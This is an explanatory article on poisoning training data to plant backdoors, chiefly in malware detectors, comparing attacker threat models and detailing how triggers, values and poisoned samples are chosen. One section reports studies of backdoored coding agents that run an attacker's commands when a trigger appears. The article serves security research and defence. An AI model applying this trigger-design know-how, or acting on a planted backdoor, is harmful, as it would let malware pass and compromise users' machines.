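# What an attacker must know to poison a model's training data: white-box and black-box threat models and the role of published feature sets

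## How outside data reaches a model and how a trigger is planted

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. Most developers get some of their training data from outside, by scraping the web, buying it, or taking it from services that anyone can contribute to. An attacker who can add material to these sources, which form the data supply chain, can influence a model without breaking into the company that trains it. The aim is often to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works as its owner expects on other inputs, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

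*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Backdoors arrived in 2017 with BadNets, an attack that adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. The resulting classifier assigns that class to any picture with the patch.

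Malware detection makes a good running example because a stranger's route into the training data is so short.

### From an upload to a trained detector

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how security companies usually build a classifier that detects malicious programs. A threat-intelligence platform accepts files from its users, including attackers. It runs a pool of existing antivirus engines on each file, and their verdicts determine whether the file is labelled malicious or benign. Security companies acquire the labelled files in bulk and may add a smaller set that their own staff have vetted. They extract features from every file, train a classifier on the features and labels, and ship it to customers, who use it to classify unlabelled files.

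Companies accept files from strangers because they need so many labelled programs, tens to hundreds of millions by Severi and colleagues' estimate. Harmless software is harder to cover than malicious software because it includes custom in-house tools, many versions of popular programs, and the same program built with different compilers. Companies buy the feed for its volume, but that volume is very hard to screen because screening takes specialist staff and tools.

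Each file is called a sample. The detectors discussed here work on a sample's feature vector rather than the raw file. A feature vector is a list of numbers that each record one measured property, such as the file's size. The feature set is the list of those properties together with the rules for computing them. Static detectors compute the features without running the program, while dynamic ones run it in a virtual machine and record what it does. Severi and colleagues targeted static detectors because many commercial products rely on them for the first check, before a file runs.

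A sample with *n* features is a point in an *n*-dimensional space. Training divides that space into a malicious region and a benign region, and the border between them is the decision boundary.

### Moving the file or moving the boundary

An attacker whose file falls on the malicious side of the model's decision boundary can try evasion or poisoning. Evasion means altering the file until it falls on the benign side, without changing the model. Poisoning means adding or altering training data to move the boundary.

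Some poisoning attacks degrade a model's overall accuracy, others target a few chosen inputs, and others plant a backdoor. A backdoor takes more work at the outset than evasion does, but the attacker can reuse the same trigger to hide many different pieces of malware, possibly from several companies that bought the same poisoned feed. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later test inputs, since the trigger pattern has to appear in both. A malware author easily controls the test input because it is the author's own program, whereas controlling a picture from somebody else's camera could be difficult.

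Severi and colleagues state the aim formally. Let *F* be the classifier that the company would have trained on clean data, and *F_b* the one it actually trains on poisoned data, the victim model. Both return 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. Let *X* stand for ordinary inputs, *X_b* for inputs that carry the trigger, *y* for the correct answer on those triggered inputs, and *y_b* for the answer the attacker wants. A perfect backdoor satisfies three conditions:

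- the two models agree on ordinary inputs: *F_b*(*X*) = *F*(*X*)
- the clean model still answers correctly when the trigger is present: *F*(*X_b*) = *y*
- the poisoned model gives the attacker's answer instead, and that answer is wrong: *F_b*(*X_b*) = *y_b*, where *y_b* ≠ *y*

The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden. The second distinguishes a backdoor from evasion, because a model trained on clean data would still catch the file with the trigger. The trigger works only because of the poisoned training data. The third condition is the attacker's goal, and for malware it always means *y* = 1 and *y_b* = 0, a malicious file that passes as benign.

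Real attacks only approximate this, so researchers report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the poisoned model gets wrong in the way the attacker wants, and separately check how much accuracy drops on clean inputs. They also report the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed tries to keep that rate low and to use a trigger that alters as few features as possible.

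A simplified classifier shows why training can produce a backdoor. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the file malicious if the total is above zero. Suppose a piece of malware scores +3, and the trigger is a set of three features fixed at particular values that contribute roughly nothing to the score in a clean model. If the training data includes many benign files with exactly those values, training lowers the three weights to fit the data better, until each value contributes, say, −1.5. Adding the trigger to the malware then lowers its score from 3 to −1.5, so the classifier labels it benign.

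In this toy model, the output for an ordinary file also shifts slightly if the file shares one of the three values, so the first condition holds only roughly. Decision trees and neural networks can respond to the combination of values instead of to each value separately, which makes it easier to keep their output for ordinary files unchanged.

Severi and colleagues describe the same process for models in general in terms of density. The poisoned samples form a cluster in the part of feature space that the trigger defines, and the decision boundary shifts to accommodate it. Other nearby samples and all the features the attacker does not control counteract this shift. The cluster can still move the boundary if it is dense enough, if few other samples surround it, or if it lies where the model's predictions already had low confidence. An attacker can increase the density by submitting more files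 and change the location by choosing different features and values.

### Why the poisoned files keep their true labels

BadNets was a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker altered the images and also labeled them falsely. Someone who uploads files to a threat-intelligence platform cannot set their labels. The labels come from several independent antivirus engines, which Severi and colleagues regard as impossible for an attacker to control.

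If the attacker followed the BadNets recipe and uploaded malware containing the trigger, antivirus engines that worked correctly would label it malicious. A classifier later trained on those labels would learn to associate the trigger with malware, making it more likely to detect files that contain the trigger.

The remaining option is the clean-label attack, in which poisoned samples keep their correct labels. The attacker takes harmless programs, adds the trigger without breaking them, and uploads them. Antivirus engines correctly label them benign. The training set then contains an unusually large number of benign files that share the trigger, which the attacker later adds to malware before releasing it.

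Honest labels have a price, though. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones. The arithmetic of logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, suggests why. Let *p* be the model's current estimate of the probability that a sample is malicious, *y* the sample's label, and *x_j* the value of feature *j*. Each training step moves the weight on feature *j* by an amount proportional to

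(*y* − *p*) · *x_j*

so a sample pulls on the weights only as hard as the model is wrong about it. Take a triggered piece of malware with a false benign label. The model is sure that the file is malicious, *p* is perhaps 0.98, and the error is large. Now take a triggered benign file with its true label. Its other features already mark it as harmless, *p* is perhaps 0.02, and the pull is 49 times weaker. The gap is smaller early in training, when the model is unsure about everything, and more complex models do not follow this formula exactly. Still, it shows the difficulty of the clean-label attacker, who has to teach the model to rely on a trigger in files that it could classify correctly without one. The choice of features and values therefore matters more than it did for BadNets, where almost any visible patch would do.

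### Poisoned data and tampered models

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data or by tampering with the model or its training process. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker controls, and they distinguish control of the training data from control of the model's parameters and control of the source code that trains it. In a pure data compromise, the developer runs its own unaltered code on its own machines, but the poisoned data produces a compromised model. In a model compromise, someone has tampered with the training process or the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model.

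BadNets assumed the second kind of access, in which a customer outsources training to the attacker or downloads a ready-made model and adapts it. Severi and colleagues doubt that this fits the security industry, where companies are cautious and either train in-house or keep control of the training software on rented hardware. The feed is therefore the more realistic way to poison a malware detector.

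An attacker who tampers with a model's weights may not need any poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent model into one with a hidden payload, and that frontier AI agents can spot the anomalous edits. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, notes that the technique requires no retraining. However the backdoor gets in, the model file need not contain malicious code. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a poisoned model has in effect learned an instruction to do what the attacker chose if the trigger appears, and it behaves normally under almost all other conditions.

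Both kinds of compromise can affect coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Many people run these agents on checkpoints, or saved copies of a model's weights, published by third parties. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report of 12 November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), including Severi, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the victim's machine. Unlike a misled malware detector, which lets a bad file through, a misled coding agent carries out the harmful action itself.

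*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the report, tested the checkpoint route. In the experiment, a simulated attacker fine-tunes an open model on poisoned examples and publishes it as a useful coding model. The agent was meant to issue the attacker's command when it read something containing the trigger. In the most successful case, it did so in 96.2% of trials on code repositories not used in training. That model scored higher than the clean original on one standard coding benchmark and slightly lower on another, so a user comparing scores would have had little reason to suspect it.

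By the researchers' formula, however, the poison made up a quarter of the training examples in that run. In a test with one of the payloads, when they cut the poison to a tenth of the size of the clean data or less, the attack never worked on unfamiliar repositories. An outsider would be very unlikely to control a quarter of somebody else's training set. Here the attacker trained the model, so from the user's point of view this is a model compromise, even though it was done with poisoned data. Controlling the training also let the attacker test the trigger and start again if it failed.

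Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a pure data compromise in the same setting. Their attacker could only add documents to the web text on which a language model first trains, up to 0.1% of the total, and knew neither the model's architecture nor the training recipe. The researchers trained the models from scratch, then turned them into command-line agents using clean data. The backdoor survived, even though the attacker could not observe or alter the training process. The largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of triggered requests when the trigger was ordinary-looking text, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. These figures are not directly comparable with the 96.2% reported by Syros and colleagues, who counted single attempts.

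To poison a malware feed, an attacker picks a trigger, works it into harmless programs and uploads them. Antivirus engines label the files, and a company buys them and then trains a classifier on them. By the time there is a model to probe, it has already been trained on the poisoned files. To change the trigger, the attacker would have to upload new files and wait for the next round of training. An evasion attacker can work against an existing model, which raises the question of what a poisoner must know about a model that has not been trained yet.

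## What white-box, grey-box and black-box mean before the model is trained

Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. In NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (settings the developer fixes before training, such as the number of layers in a neural network). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge of the system or none. This attacker may be able to send inputs to the model and see its answers (query access), but has no other information about how the developer trained it.

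A grey-box attacker knows more than a black-box attacker but less than a white-box one. The attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or the whole model but not its training data. Vassilev and colleagues list two other common grey-box assumptions: that the attacker has data from the same distribution as the training data, and that the attacker knows the feature representation. They call the second assumption important where developers extract features before training, such as in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare.

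*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image's pixels as its features, as other work on black-box attacks does, so anyone who has the image also has its feature vector. By contrast, the developer of a malware detector has to decide what to measure in a file. Someone who has only the file can't tell whether the model uses its size, the functions it imports or something else, or how the developer turned each property into a number.

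### Knowing a model and knowing its recipe

These definitions suit evasion better than poisoning, because a poisoner has to act before the victim model's weights exist.

Demontis and colleagues write the attacker's knowledge as a list of four items:

κ = (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*)

*D* is the training data, *X* the feature set, *f* the learning algorithm (along with the quantity it minimises), and *w* the parameters after training. A white-box attacker knows all four. In evasion, this attacker looks for an altered input *x′*, within the changes that the application allows, that makes the model as wrong as possible:

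maximise ℓ(*y*, *x′*, *w*) over *x′*

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is when the correct answer is *y*. The attacker varies *x′* while *w* stays fixed. A poisoner instead adds a set of samples *D_p* to the training data, and the parameters then depend on that choice:

*w*(*D_p*) = the parameters that minimise the loss on *D* and *D_p* together

To judge a candidate set of poisoned files, the attacker has to work out what model training on it would produce. Demontis and colleagues note that this makes poisoning attacks harder to derive than evasion attacks.

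In the simplified classifier from earlier, a piece of malware scores +3 and the trigger adds roughly nothing in a clean model. After training on the poisoned files, the trigger adds −4.5. An attacker who stole the clean model would learn that the malware's score has to fall by more than 3 and that the trigger does not yet lower it, but would not find the −4.5 there. An attacker who had the training data and the training program could find it by adding the poisoned files and running the training privately.

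The training data and training program are more useful to a poisoner than a stolen copy of the model, because the poisoner can use them to test the poison and also to train a close copy of the clean model. These trial runs won't exactly match the victim's, since neural networks usually start from random parameters and take their data in random order. If the data comes from a malware feed, the attacker also can't have all of the next training set, because it will include files that other people have not uploaded yet.

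Vassilev and colleagues' white-box definition lists knowledge of the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. All three belong to the recipe, so a poisoner could meet the definition as worded. Papers on poisoning interpret "full knowledge" in different ways. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), a white-box attacker knows the clean training data, the architecture and the training scheme, and that the test set will contain the target input. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), the attacker also knows the parameter values at every step of training and can change objectives as the model develops. That assumption is reasonable for a mathematical guarantee, which should hold against any attacker, but someone who uploads files to a threat-intelligence platform cannot watch the customer's training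 run.

When the attacker has limited knowledge, researchers typically assume that they know the feature set and the learning algorithm but not the training data, according to *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). The attacker collects substitute data from similar sources and trains a surrogate model on it to estimate the victim model's parameters. The paper also covers the reverse case, in which the attacker has the training data, perhaps because it is public, but has to guess the algorithm.

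Sometimes part of the victim model exists in advance. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies malware detectors that a company updates by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on newly collected files. By querying the detector before the update, the attacker learns about the current version, whose parameters are the starting point for the victim model.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a form of fine-tuning that reveals more to an attacker. The developer downloads a pretrained model, leaves unchanged the part that turns inputs into internal features, and trains only the final classifier on new data. An attacker who can download the same model can inspect that part of the victim model, including its weights, before the developer starts training.

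### The four dimensions of FAIL

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, argued that the usual labels were too rigid for real systems. They cited one earlier paper in which a black-box attacker knew the full feature representation and another in which the attacker knew only the raw data. They also gave the example of a commercial malware detector, where an attacker could know a lot about one component and nothing about another. The detector might combine a publicly known architecture with private training data from customers' machines. Some of its features, such as the system calls a program makes, would be public, while others, such as the program's reputation score, would be undisclosed.

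Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give it its name: features, algorithms, instances and leverage. Let *x* be a feature vector with entries *x_i*. The attacker then has:

- feature knowledge, *R* = {*x_i* : *x_i* is readable}, the features that the attacker knows
- algorithm knowledge, *A′*, the learning algorithm that the attacker uses to craft the poison, which may differ from the victim's algorithm *A*
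- instance knowledge, *S′*, the labelled training examples that the attacker has, which may be a subset or only an approximation of the victim's
- leverage, *W* = {*x_i* : *x_i* is writable}, the features that the attacker can modify

If *R* lacks some features, or *A′* differs from *A*, the attacker's surrogate model only approximates the victim's. If *S′* differs from the victim's data, the poison may exploit regions that are empty in *S′* but filled in the victim's data, and the attacker will overestimate its effect. A small *W* confines the poisoned samples to part of feature space, which limits how far they can shift the decision boundary. Suciu and colleagues note that an attacker with partial leverage must compensate with extra effort, such as crafting more poisoned samples.

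They also wrote a set of questions for placing a system on each dimension. For features, they ask which ones the developer could keep secret and whether the attacker could get the exact values, since a developer might publish a feature's name but coarsen its values in a way outsiders don't know. For algorithms, they ask whether the type of algorithm, the training procedure and the parameters are secret. For instances, they ask, among other things, whether the attacker has enough of them to train a robust classifier. For leverage, they ask which features the attacker can modify and what side effects those changes have.

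Nearly all of these questions make sense before training of the victim model begins, because they concern the training recipe. The exception is the question about parameters. At that stage, a poisoner can only know the parameters of an earlier version or of a part that the developer reuses.

### Features an attacker knows and features an attacker can change

An attacker can know a feature without being able to change it. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated attacker nearly complete knowledge. The attacker designs the trigger using the victim's original training data and a classifier of the same type as the victim's. But the trigger can use less than 1% of the features in EMBER, a public dataset of feature vectors from Windows programs: 17 of 2,381 in the 2018 version, or 19 of 2,568 in the 2024 version. The attacker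 knows the other features too, but Utomo and colleagues exclude them to limit the trigger to features that an attacker could plausibly alter in a real program.

Suciu and colleagues point out that an attacker can indirectly change a feature even if it is secret. One of the systems they studied predicts which software vulnerabilities hackers will exploit, partly from what people write about them on Twitter. An attacker who posts tweets to change how often certain words appear also raises the tweet count, even if the attacker doesn't know that the model uses that count. The attacker can't change the features that come from public vulnerability databases.

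An attacker may control more than features. Vassilev and colleagues list attackers' capabilities separately, including query access and control over labels. They describe label flipping, in which the attacker supplies training examples with wrong labels, as a simple black-box poisoning strategy. It requires no knowledge of the model, but it does require control over labels, which somebody who uploads programs to a threat-intelligence platform doesn't have.

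Some papers use the box labels to describe an attacker's control rather than knowledge. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), black-box means that the attacker has less control over training than the model's builder and has to keep the poisoning rate low to avoid notice. White-box means that the attacker is the builder and could poison the entire training set. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, combines access and control in one scale. Its grey-box attacker can poison a subset of the data but can't control the model or its training.

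An outsider who slips files into a malware feed would therefore be black-box under one paper's usage and grey-box under the other's. Under NIST's definitions, the label would depend on what the outsider knows, which a reader can't tell from either paper's label.

### Six attackers on the same four dimensions

The table below places six attackers on the FAIL dimensions, using only what each paper assumes. Three are the attackers of Utomo and colleagues, Xin and colleagues, and Severi and colleagues, the last being the black-box version with restricted leverage. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) describe a grey-box attacker against a detector that its owner retrains as new files arrive. The other two attackers target image classifiers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how to choose which images to poison in *Diversity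 Matters*, and Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a fixed trigger that the attacker derives without data in *Checkerboard*. The table lists queries under the algorithm because FAIL has no dimension for them and the answers reveal something about the model.

| Attacker | Label in the paper | Features known | Algorithm known | Training instances known | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utomo and colleagues | None | All | Same type of classifier | The original training set | 17 of 2,381 or 19 of 2,568 features; no control of labels |
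| Dolejš and colleagues | Grey-box | Nearly the same feature mapping as the victim's | Surrogate of a different type | Public data, not the private training set | Changes to a file that keep the program working |
| Severi and colleagues | Black-box | All | Not the architecture or parameters, but can query a model | Training data available | 17 of 2,351 features; no control of labels |
| *Diversity Matters* | Black-box | Pixels | Nothing | The whole clean training set | Pixels and labels of a few chosen images |
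| Xin and colleagues | Score-based black-box | Raw bytes; the model has no hand-made feature set | Only the scores that the current version returns | None specified | Bytes that do not affect how the program runs; no control of labels |
| *Checkerboard* | None | Pixels | Nothing | None when designing the trigger, then images of the target class | Small pixel changes to some of those images; no control of labels |

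The three attackers labelled black-box have little in common. The attacker in Severi and colleagues' paper can query a model and knows the whole feature set, which Vassilev and colleagues list as a common grey-box assumption. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* makes no queries and knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training procedure, but has every clean training example and can relabel some of them. Xin and colleagues' attacker comes closest to NIST's definition of black-box, since it sees only the maliciousness scores the detector gives before it is updated.

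These attackers can't be ranked simply by how much they know. The one in *Diversity Matters* has more training data, but the one in *RAMP* can observe a model that the other cannot. They also differ in what they control, since the image attacker sets false labels while the malware attacker has to leave the correct ones in place.

Demontis and colleagues use another definition, in which the black-box attacker knows the feature set but not the training data or the type of classifier, and cannot make queries. Cinà and colleagues note that researchers generally use "black-box" for attacks through surrogate models, even though these attacks assume partial knowledge of the data or the model. They add that most poisoning attacks in black-box settings use surrogate models.

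*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses its own definitions of all three labels. Its white-box attacker knows the victim's architecture and has a small dataset from the same distribution as the victim's, but does not know the trained weights. NIST's wording would make this attacker grey-box, because it lacks the actual training set. The paper's black-box attacker has no direct knowledge even of the victim's task and must rely on public substitutes and synthetic data. Xin and colleagues' attacker would not count as black-box under this definition, because it knows that the target is a malware detector.

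Success rates for two "black-box" attacks may therefore not be comparable, because the attackers may have known different things. The attack with the higher rate may have a better trigger, or its attacker may have had the training set.

### Practical attackers and worst-case attackers

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because the attacker needs no knowledge of the system and uses interfaces available for normal use. They say white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions but are worth studying to test a system against the worst case and evaluate possible defences.

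The argument from ordinary interfaces fits evasion well, because an attacker who can query the model can test altered versions of a file until one passes. But poisoning requires a way to alter the training data, and queries made before the poisoning can test only the unpoisoned model. Demontis and colleagues, who study both kinds of attack, give their black-box attacker no queries and call that the most realistic threat model.

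An attack that requires little knowledge of the model may still be impractical because it requires altering too much training data or making too many queries. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) used a questionnaire to compare research assumptions with how AI is used in practice. In its sample, access to training data and models was often constrained. Poisoning and backdoor research assumed that attackers could alter impractically large shares of the training data, and research on black-box evasion assumed that they could make an impractical number of queries.

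If a defence stops a white-box attack, whose designer had the full recipe, the same kind of attack should do no better when its designer knows less, provided that its leverage and the number of poisoned samples stay the same. Demontis and colleagues therefore describe the result of a white-box test as an empirical upper bound on the damage. The bound is empirical because it covers only the attack that the researchers ran, and somebody may devise a stronger one.

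Success in a white-box test is harder to interpret, because an attack that works with the full training recipe may fail for an attacker who doesn't know it. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* adopts the white-box setting to measure the strongest possible threat, partly because attacks through surrogate models perform severely worse. Many security companies keep their models private, and Suciu and colleagues warn that tests that overestimate the attacker misrepresent the danger to real applications.

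NIST's ranking is too simple for poisoning. White-box tests are the right way to find out whether a defence holds, but neither those tests nor the label "black-box" indicates how likely an attack is. Judging that requires a threat model that matches how an attacker could get data into the training set. On a malware feed, a plausible outsider can upload working programs but not set their labels, may be able to scan files with the current product, and may know some or all of the features. In NIST's terms, this is a grey-box attacker, who can influence perhaps a few dozen features.

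## What an attacker must decide to design a trigger

To design a trigger for a malware detector, an attacker has to choose features, their values, and the harmless programs that will carry them into the training data. A feature is useful only if the model uses it, so the attacker needs to know something about the feature set. The best value for a feature depends on how common each value is in the training data. Knowing how heavily the model weighs each feature helps the attacker choose both features and programs, because training on a program that the model already classifies as harmless changes the model little.

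### Choosing features that the model uses

In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues attacked two neural networks that read a file's raw bytes. In their simplest clean-label attack, the trigger was a random sequence of bytes added to harmless programs. One network, MalConv, never properly learned the trigger, whatever the length of the sequence or the number of poisoned files. On the other network, the attack gave acceptable results only at poisoning rates that the researchers call unrealistic.

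When the researchers also controlled the labels, both networks learned a trigger of this kind. This showed that the bytes did reach the models, but with true labels, training did little to make the networks rely on them. D'Onghia and colleagues also suspected that the pooling layers, which condense the features a network extracts, played a part. Their next attack used a pattern in those internal features as the trigger. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the model needed 32 poisoned files in a set of 32,000 to make the trigger work every time.

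A hand-made feature set makes designing a trigger easier, because an attacker who has the list knows the model's inputs. But the list doesn't show how much each feature affects the model's decisions, and a model trained on more than 2,000 features may hardly use some of them. Severi and colleagues looked for features with a large influence. Decision trees and neural networks store that information differently, so the researchers measured influence with SHAP, which works for any type of model.

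### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP stands for Shapley additive explanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it to explain single predictions of complex models. It represents the prediction for one file as a sum:

*g*(*x*) = φ₀ + Σ φ_j *x_j*

Here φ₀ is the model's average prediction, and each φ_j is the amount by which feature *j* moves the prediction for this file away from that average. Elsewhere *x_j* means the value of a feature, but in Lundberg and Lee's definition it is 1 if the explanation takes the feature into account and 0 if it leaves the feature out. When every *x_j* is 1, the sum equals the model's output. For a malware detector, a positive φ_j moves the score towards malicious and a negative one towards benign.

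A feature's effect on a model's score can depend on which other features are already included, so SHAP averages the effect over all possible orders of adding the features. Suppose a detector's average score is 0.5 and it gives one file a score of 3.5, using only the file's size and the number of functions it imports. Adding the size first raises the expected score to 1.5, and the import count then raises it to 3.5. In the opposite order, the import count raises it to 1 and the size then raises it to 3.5. The size adds 1 in one order and 2.5 in the other, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.75. The import count adds 2 and 0.5, so its SHAP value is 1.25. The two SHAP values and the detector's average score of 0.5 add up to the file's score of 3.5.

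For a model that only multiplies features by weights and adds them up, there is a shortcut. If the features are independent of one another, then

φ_j = *w_j* · (*x_j* − average of *x_j*)

A SHAP value describes one feature in one file. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.5 and an average value of 4 contributes +3 in a file where its value is 10, and nothing in a file where its value is 4. To judge a feature as a whole, Severi and colleagues added up its SHAP values over the dataset in two ways. The plain sum shows which class the feature pushes the model towards overall, while the sum of absolute values shows how much it matters regardless of class. If a feature contributes +2 in half the files and −2 in the other half, its plain sum is zero even though it affects the model's output in every file.

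Computing exact SHAP values requires comparing the model's output across every subset of the features, and 17 features have 131,072 subsets. In practice, researchers use approximations. Some rely on the model's internal structure, but another needs only its outputs, so an attacker could in principle use it by querying the target model or working on a surrogate.

SHAP values near zero suggest that the poison has little evidence to overcome in the clean model, but they don't show how a model trained on the poisoned data will respond to the poison.

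### Rare values and common combinations

Severi and colleagues used only values that occur in real benign files, because an arbitrary number might make no sense in a program. Within that limit, an attacker can look for values that very few files have or values that many benign files share.

An attacker needs fewer poisoned files if the trigger uses a value that is rare in the training data. Suppose that 2 benign and 2 malicious files have a certain value, so the value doesn't help predict whether a file is malicious. The attacker adds 10 poisoned benign files with the same value. Now 12 of the 14 files that have it are benign, or 86%. If the value had instead occurred in 300 benign and 300 malicious files, adding 10 poisoned files would make only 310 of 610 benign, or 51%. The attacker would need 1,500 poisoned files to reach 86%.

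These percentages show how much evidence the attacker has to outweigh, but they are not a real model's predictions, because a real model also uses the other features of those files. Tian, Kong and colleagues (2025) explain the effect in *Density Boosts Everything*. If few training files have a certain value, a model can give that value a very large weight to fit those few better, with little loss of accuracy on the rest. This can happen without an attacker. For one feature in the EMBER dataset, they found that files with extremely high values were very likely to pass as benign.

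Malware data contains many such values. The same paper compared EMBER and two other malware datasets with seven ordinary tabular ones, and found that the malware datasets had more features where one value dominates and the others are rare, especially EMBER and the Android set. When the researchers merged rare values and filled thinly populated ranges during training, the success rate of a rare-value backdoor fell from 99.99% to 23.71%, even though they used a hundred times as many poisoned files as in the test without these changes. This is good evidence that much of the attack's success comes from the rarity of the values.

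Severi and colleagues based one of their two strategies on this idea, targeting regions where the model has little evidence either way. The attacker picks the most important features overall and separately chooses a value for each, either the rarest or one that has little influence on the clean model. These separate choices soon produce a combination that exists nowhere in the data. In their tests, three or four features were enough to separate the trigger from every real file, even though each value on its own occurred in some benign program.

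Their other strategy copies a combination of values that is already common among benign files. It builds the trigger one feature at a time, favouring common values that push the model towards a benign classification. After each step it narrows the search to files that contain all the values chosen so far, so the final combination occurs in real files. Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of real files shared the full combination.

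In the invented example, this would be like choosing a value found in 900 benign files and 100 malicious ones. Ten poisoned files barely change its benign share, from 90.0% to 90.1%, but the value was already strongly associated with benign files before the poisoning. It can therefore be hard to tell how much of the attack's success comes from poisoning. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, tried common-combination triggers on a neural network trained without poisoned data. Four features made the network miss 56% of the malware it would otherwise have caught, and sixteen made it miss 81%.

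Such a trigger fails the second condition for a perfect backdoor, that the clean model should still answer correctly when the trigger is present. The trigger's effect on the clean model may help an attacker, but a researcher measuring poisoning has to separate it from the effect of the poisoned data, for instance by counting only triggered files that the clean model still detects.

*Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* also gives reason to doubt that the attacker needs SHAP. Its method chooses triggers by counting values in the dataset, without using a model. It finds features where one value dominates, then picks a value from the emptiest part of each feature's range. In a test where the attacker had the full training data, the researchers poisoned 30 files, or 0.01% of the benign set, and used triggers of four features. The poisoned neural network detected between 49% and 60% of malware when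 the trigger was chosen through SHAP, but only 0.2% when it was chosen by counting.

When the researchers designed the attack on a neural network and used it against LightGBM, a widely used model made of many small decision trees, the attack was fairly weak and counting no longer did better than SHAP. They attributed this to the if-then rules that tree models rely on. How useful a value's frequency is to an attacker therefore depends partly on the type of model.

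### Choosing which samples to poison

For the experiment with 30 files, the researchers also chose the benign files carefully. They explain why with a toy classifier that has two features, one that separates malware from benign files well and one that is nearly useless. If the attacker puts a rare value of the second feature into typical benign files, the model can still classify them correctly by the first feature, so it doesn't need a new rule. If the attacker instead puts a common value of the second feature into benign files that look malicious on the first, a new rule based on that value would misclassify many other files. The attacker should therefore put a rare value into benign files that look malicious. The model can't classify these files correctly by the first feature, and a rule based on the rare value would cause almost no errors on other files.

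The training formula for logistic regression supports the same conclusion. A benign file that the model scores as 40% likely to be malicious changes the weights 20 times as much as a typical one scored at 2%, and its label is still correct.

To find such files, Tian and colleagues used classifiers trained on parts of the data to score how unusual each benign file looked, then took files from the most unusual 1%. D'Onghia and colleagues recommend using harmless programs that the current detector wrongly flags as malicious, and found that ordinary harmless programs produced a slightly less effective backdoor. Using wrongly flagged programs is risky for a clean-label attacker, because if the antivirus engines that label the feed make the same mistake, the poisoned file gets a malicious label and works against the attacker.

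Xin and colleagues also point out that an attacker can pick benign programs that resemble malware in feature space only if the attacker knows how the detector represents files and enough suitable programs exist.

An attacker who poisons images can often use a representation from an existing model. *Wicked Oddities* (Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who supplies the pictures for a single class and knows nothing about the other classes or the victim model. The attacker runs the pictures through a publicly available pretrained model and picks those that lie furthest from their nearest neighbours. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker poisoned 5% of the target class, or 0.5% of the training data. A small patch worked 31% of the time when added to randomly chosen pictures, and 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the pretrained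 model, when added to pictures chosen by this method. For a pattern blended into the picture, the gain was smaller, from 29% to between 45% and 48%.

Adding more poisoned files doesn't always make up for choosing them poorly. Severi and colleagues chose theirs at random, and against LightGBM the attack improved steadily as they added more. With an eight-feature trigger, the model detected 31% of triggered malware after 1,500 poisoned files and almost none after 12,000. Against their neural network, quadrupling the number of poisoned files weakened the attack. With a sixteen-feature trigger, the network detected 21% of triggered malware after 3,000 poisoned files and 54% after 12,000.

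Tian and colleagues found the same pattern when they added typical benign files to the poison, and they concluded that a large number of such files limits the trigger's influence on a neural network. The effect was much weaker with unusual files. In one test on EMBER, a single well-chosen poisoned file made the network miss all the triggered malware.

### Strength against detectability

A value that is easy to turn into a trigger can also be easy to find. In the invented example, 10 of the 14 files with the rare value are poisoned, so anyone who examines those files will mostly find poisoned ones. Only 10 of the 610 files with the common value are poisoned.

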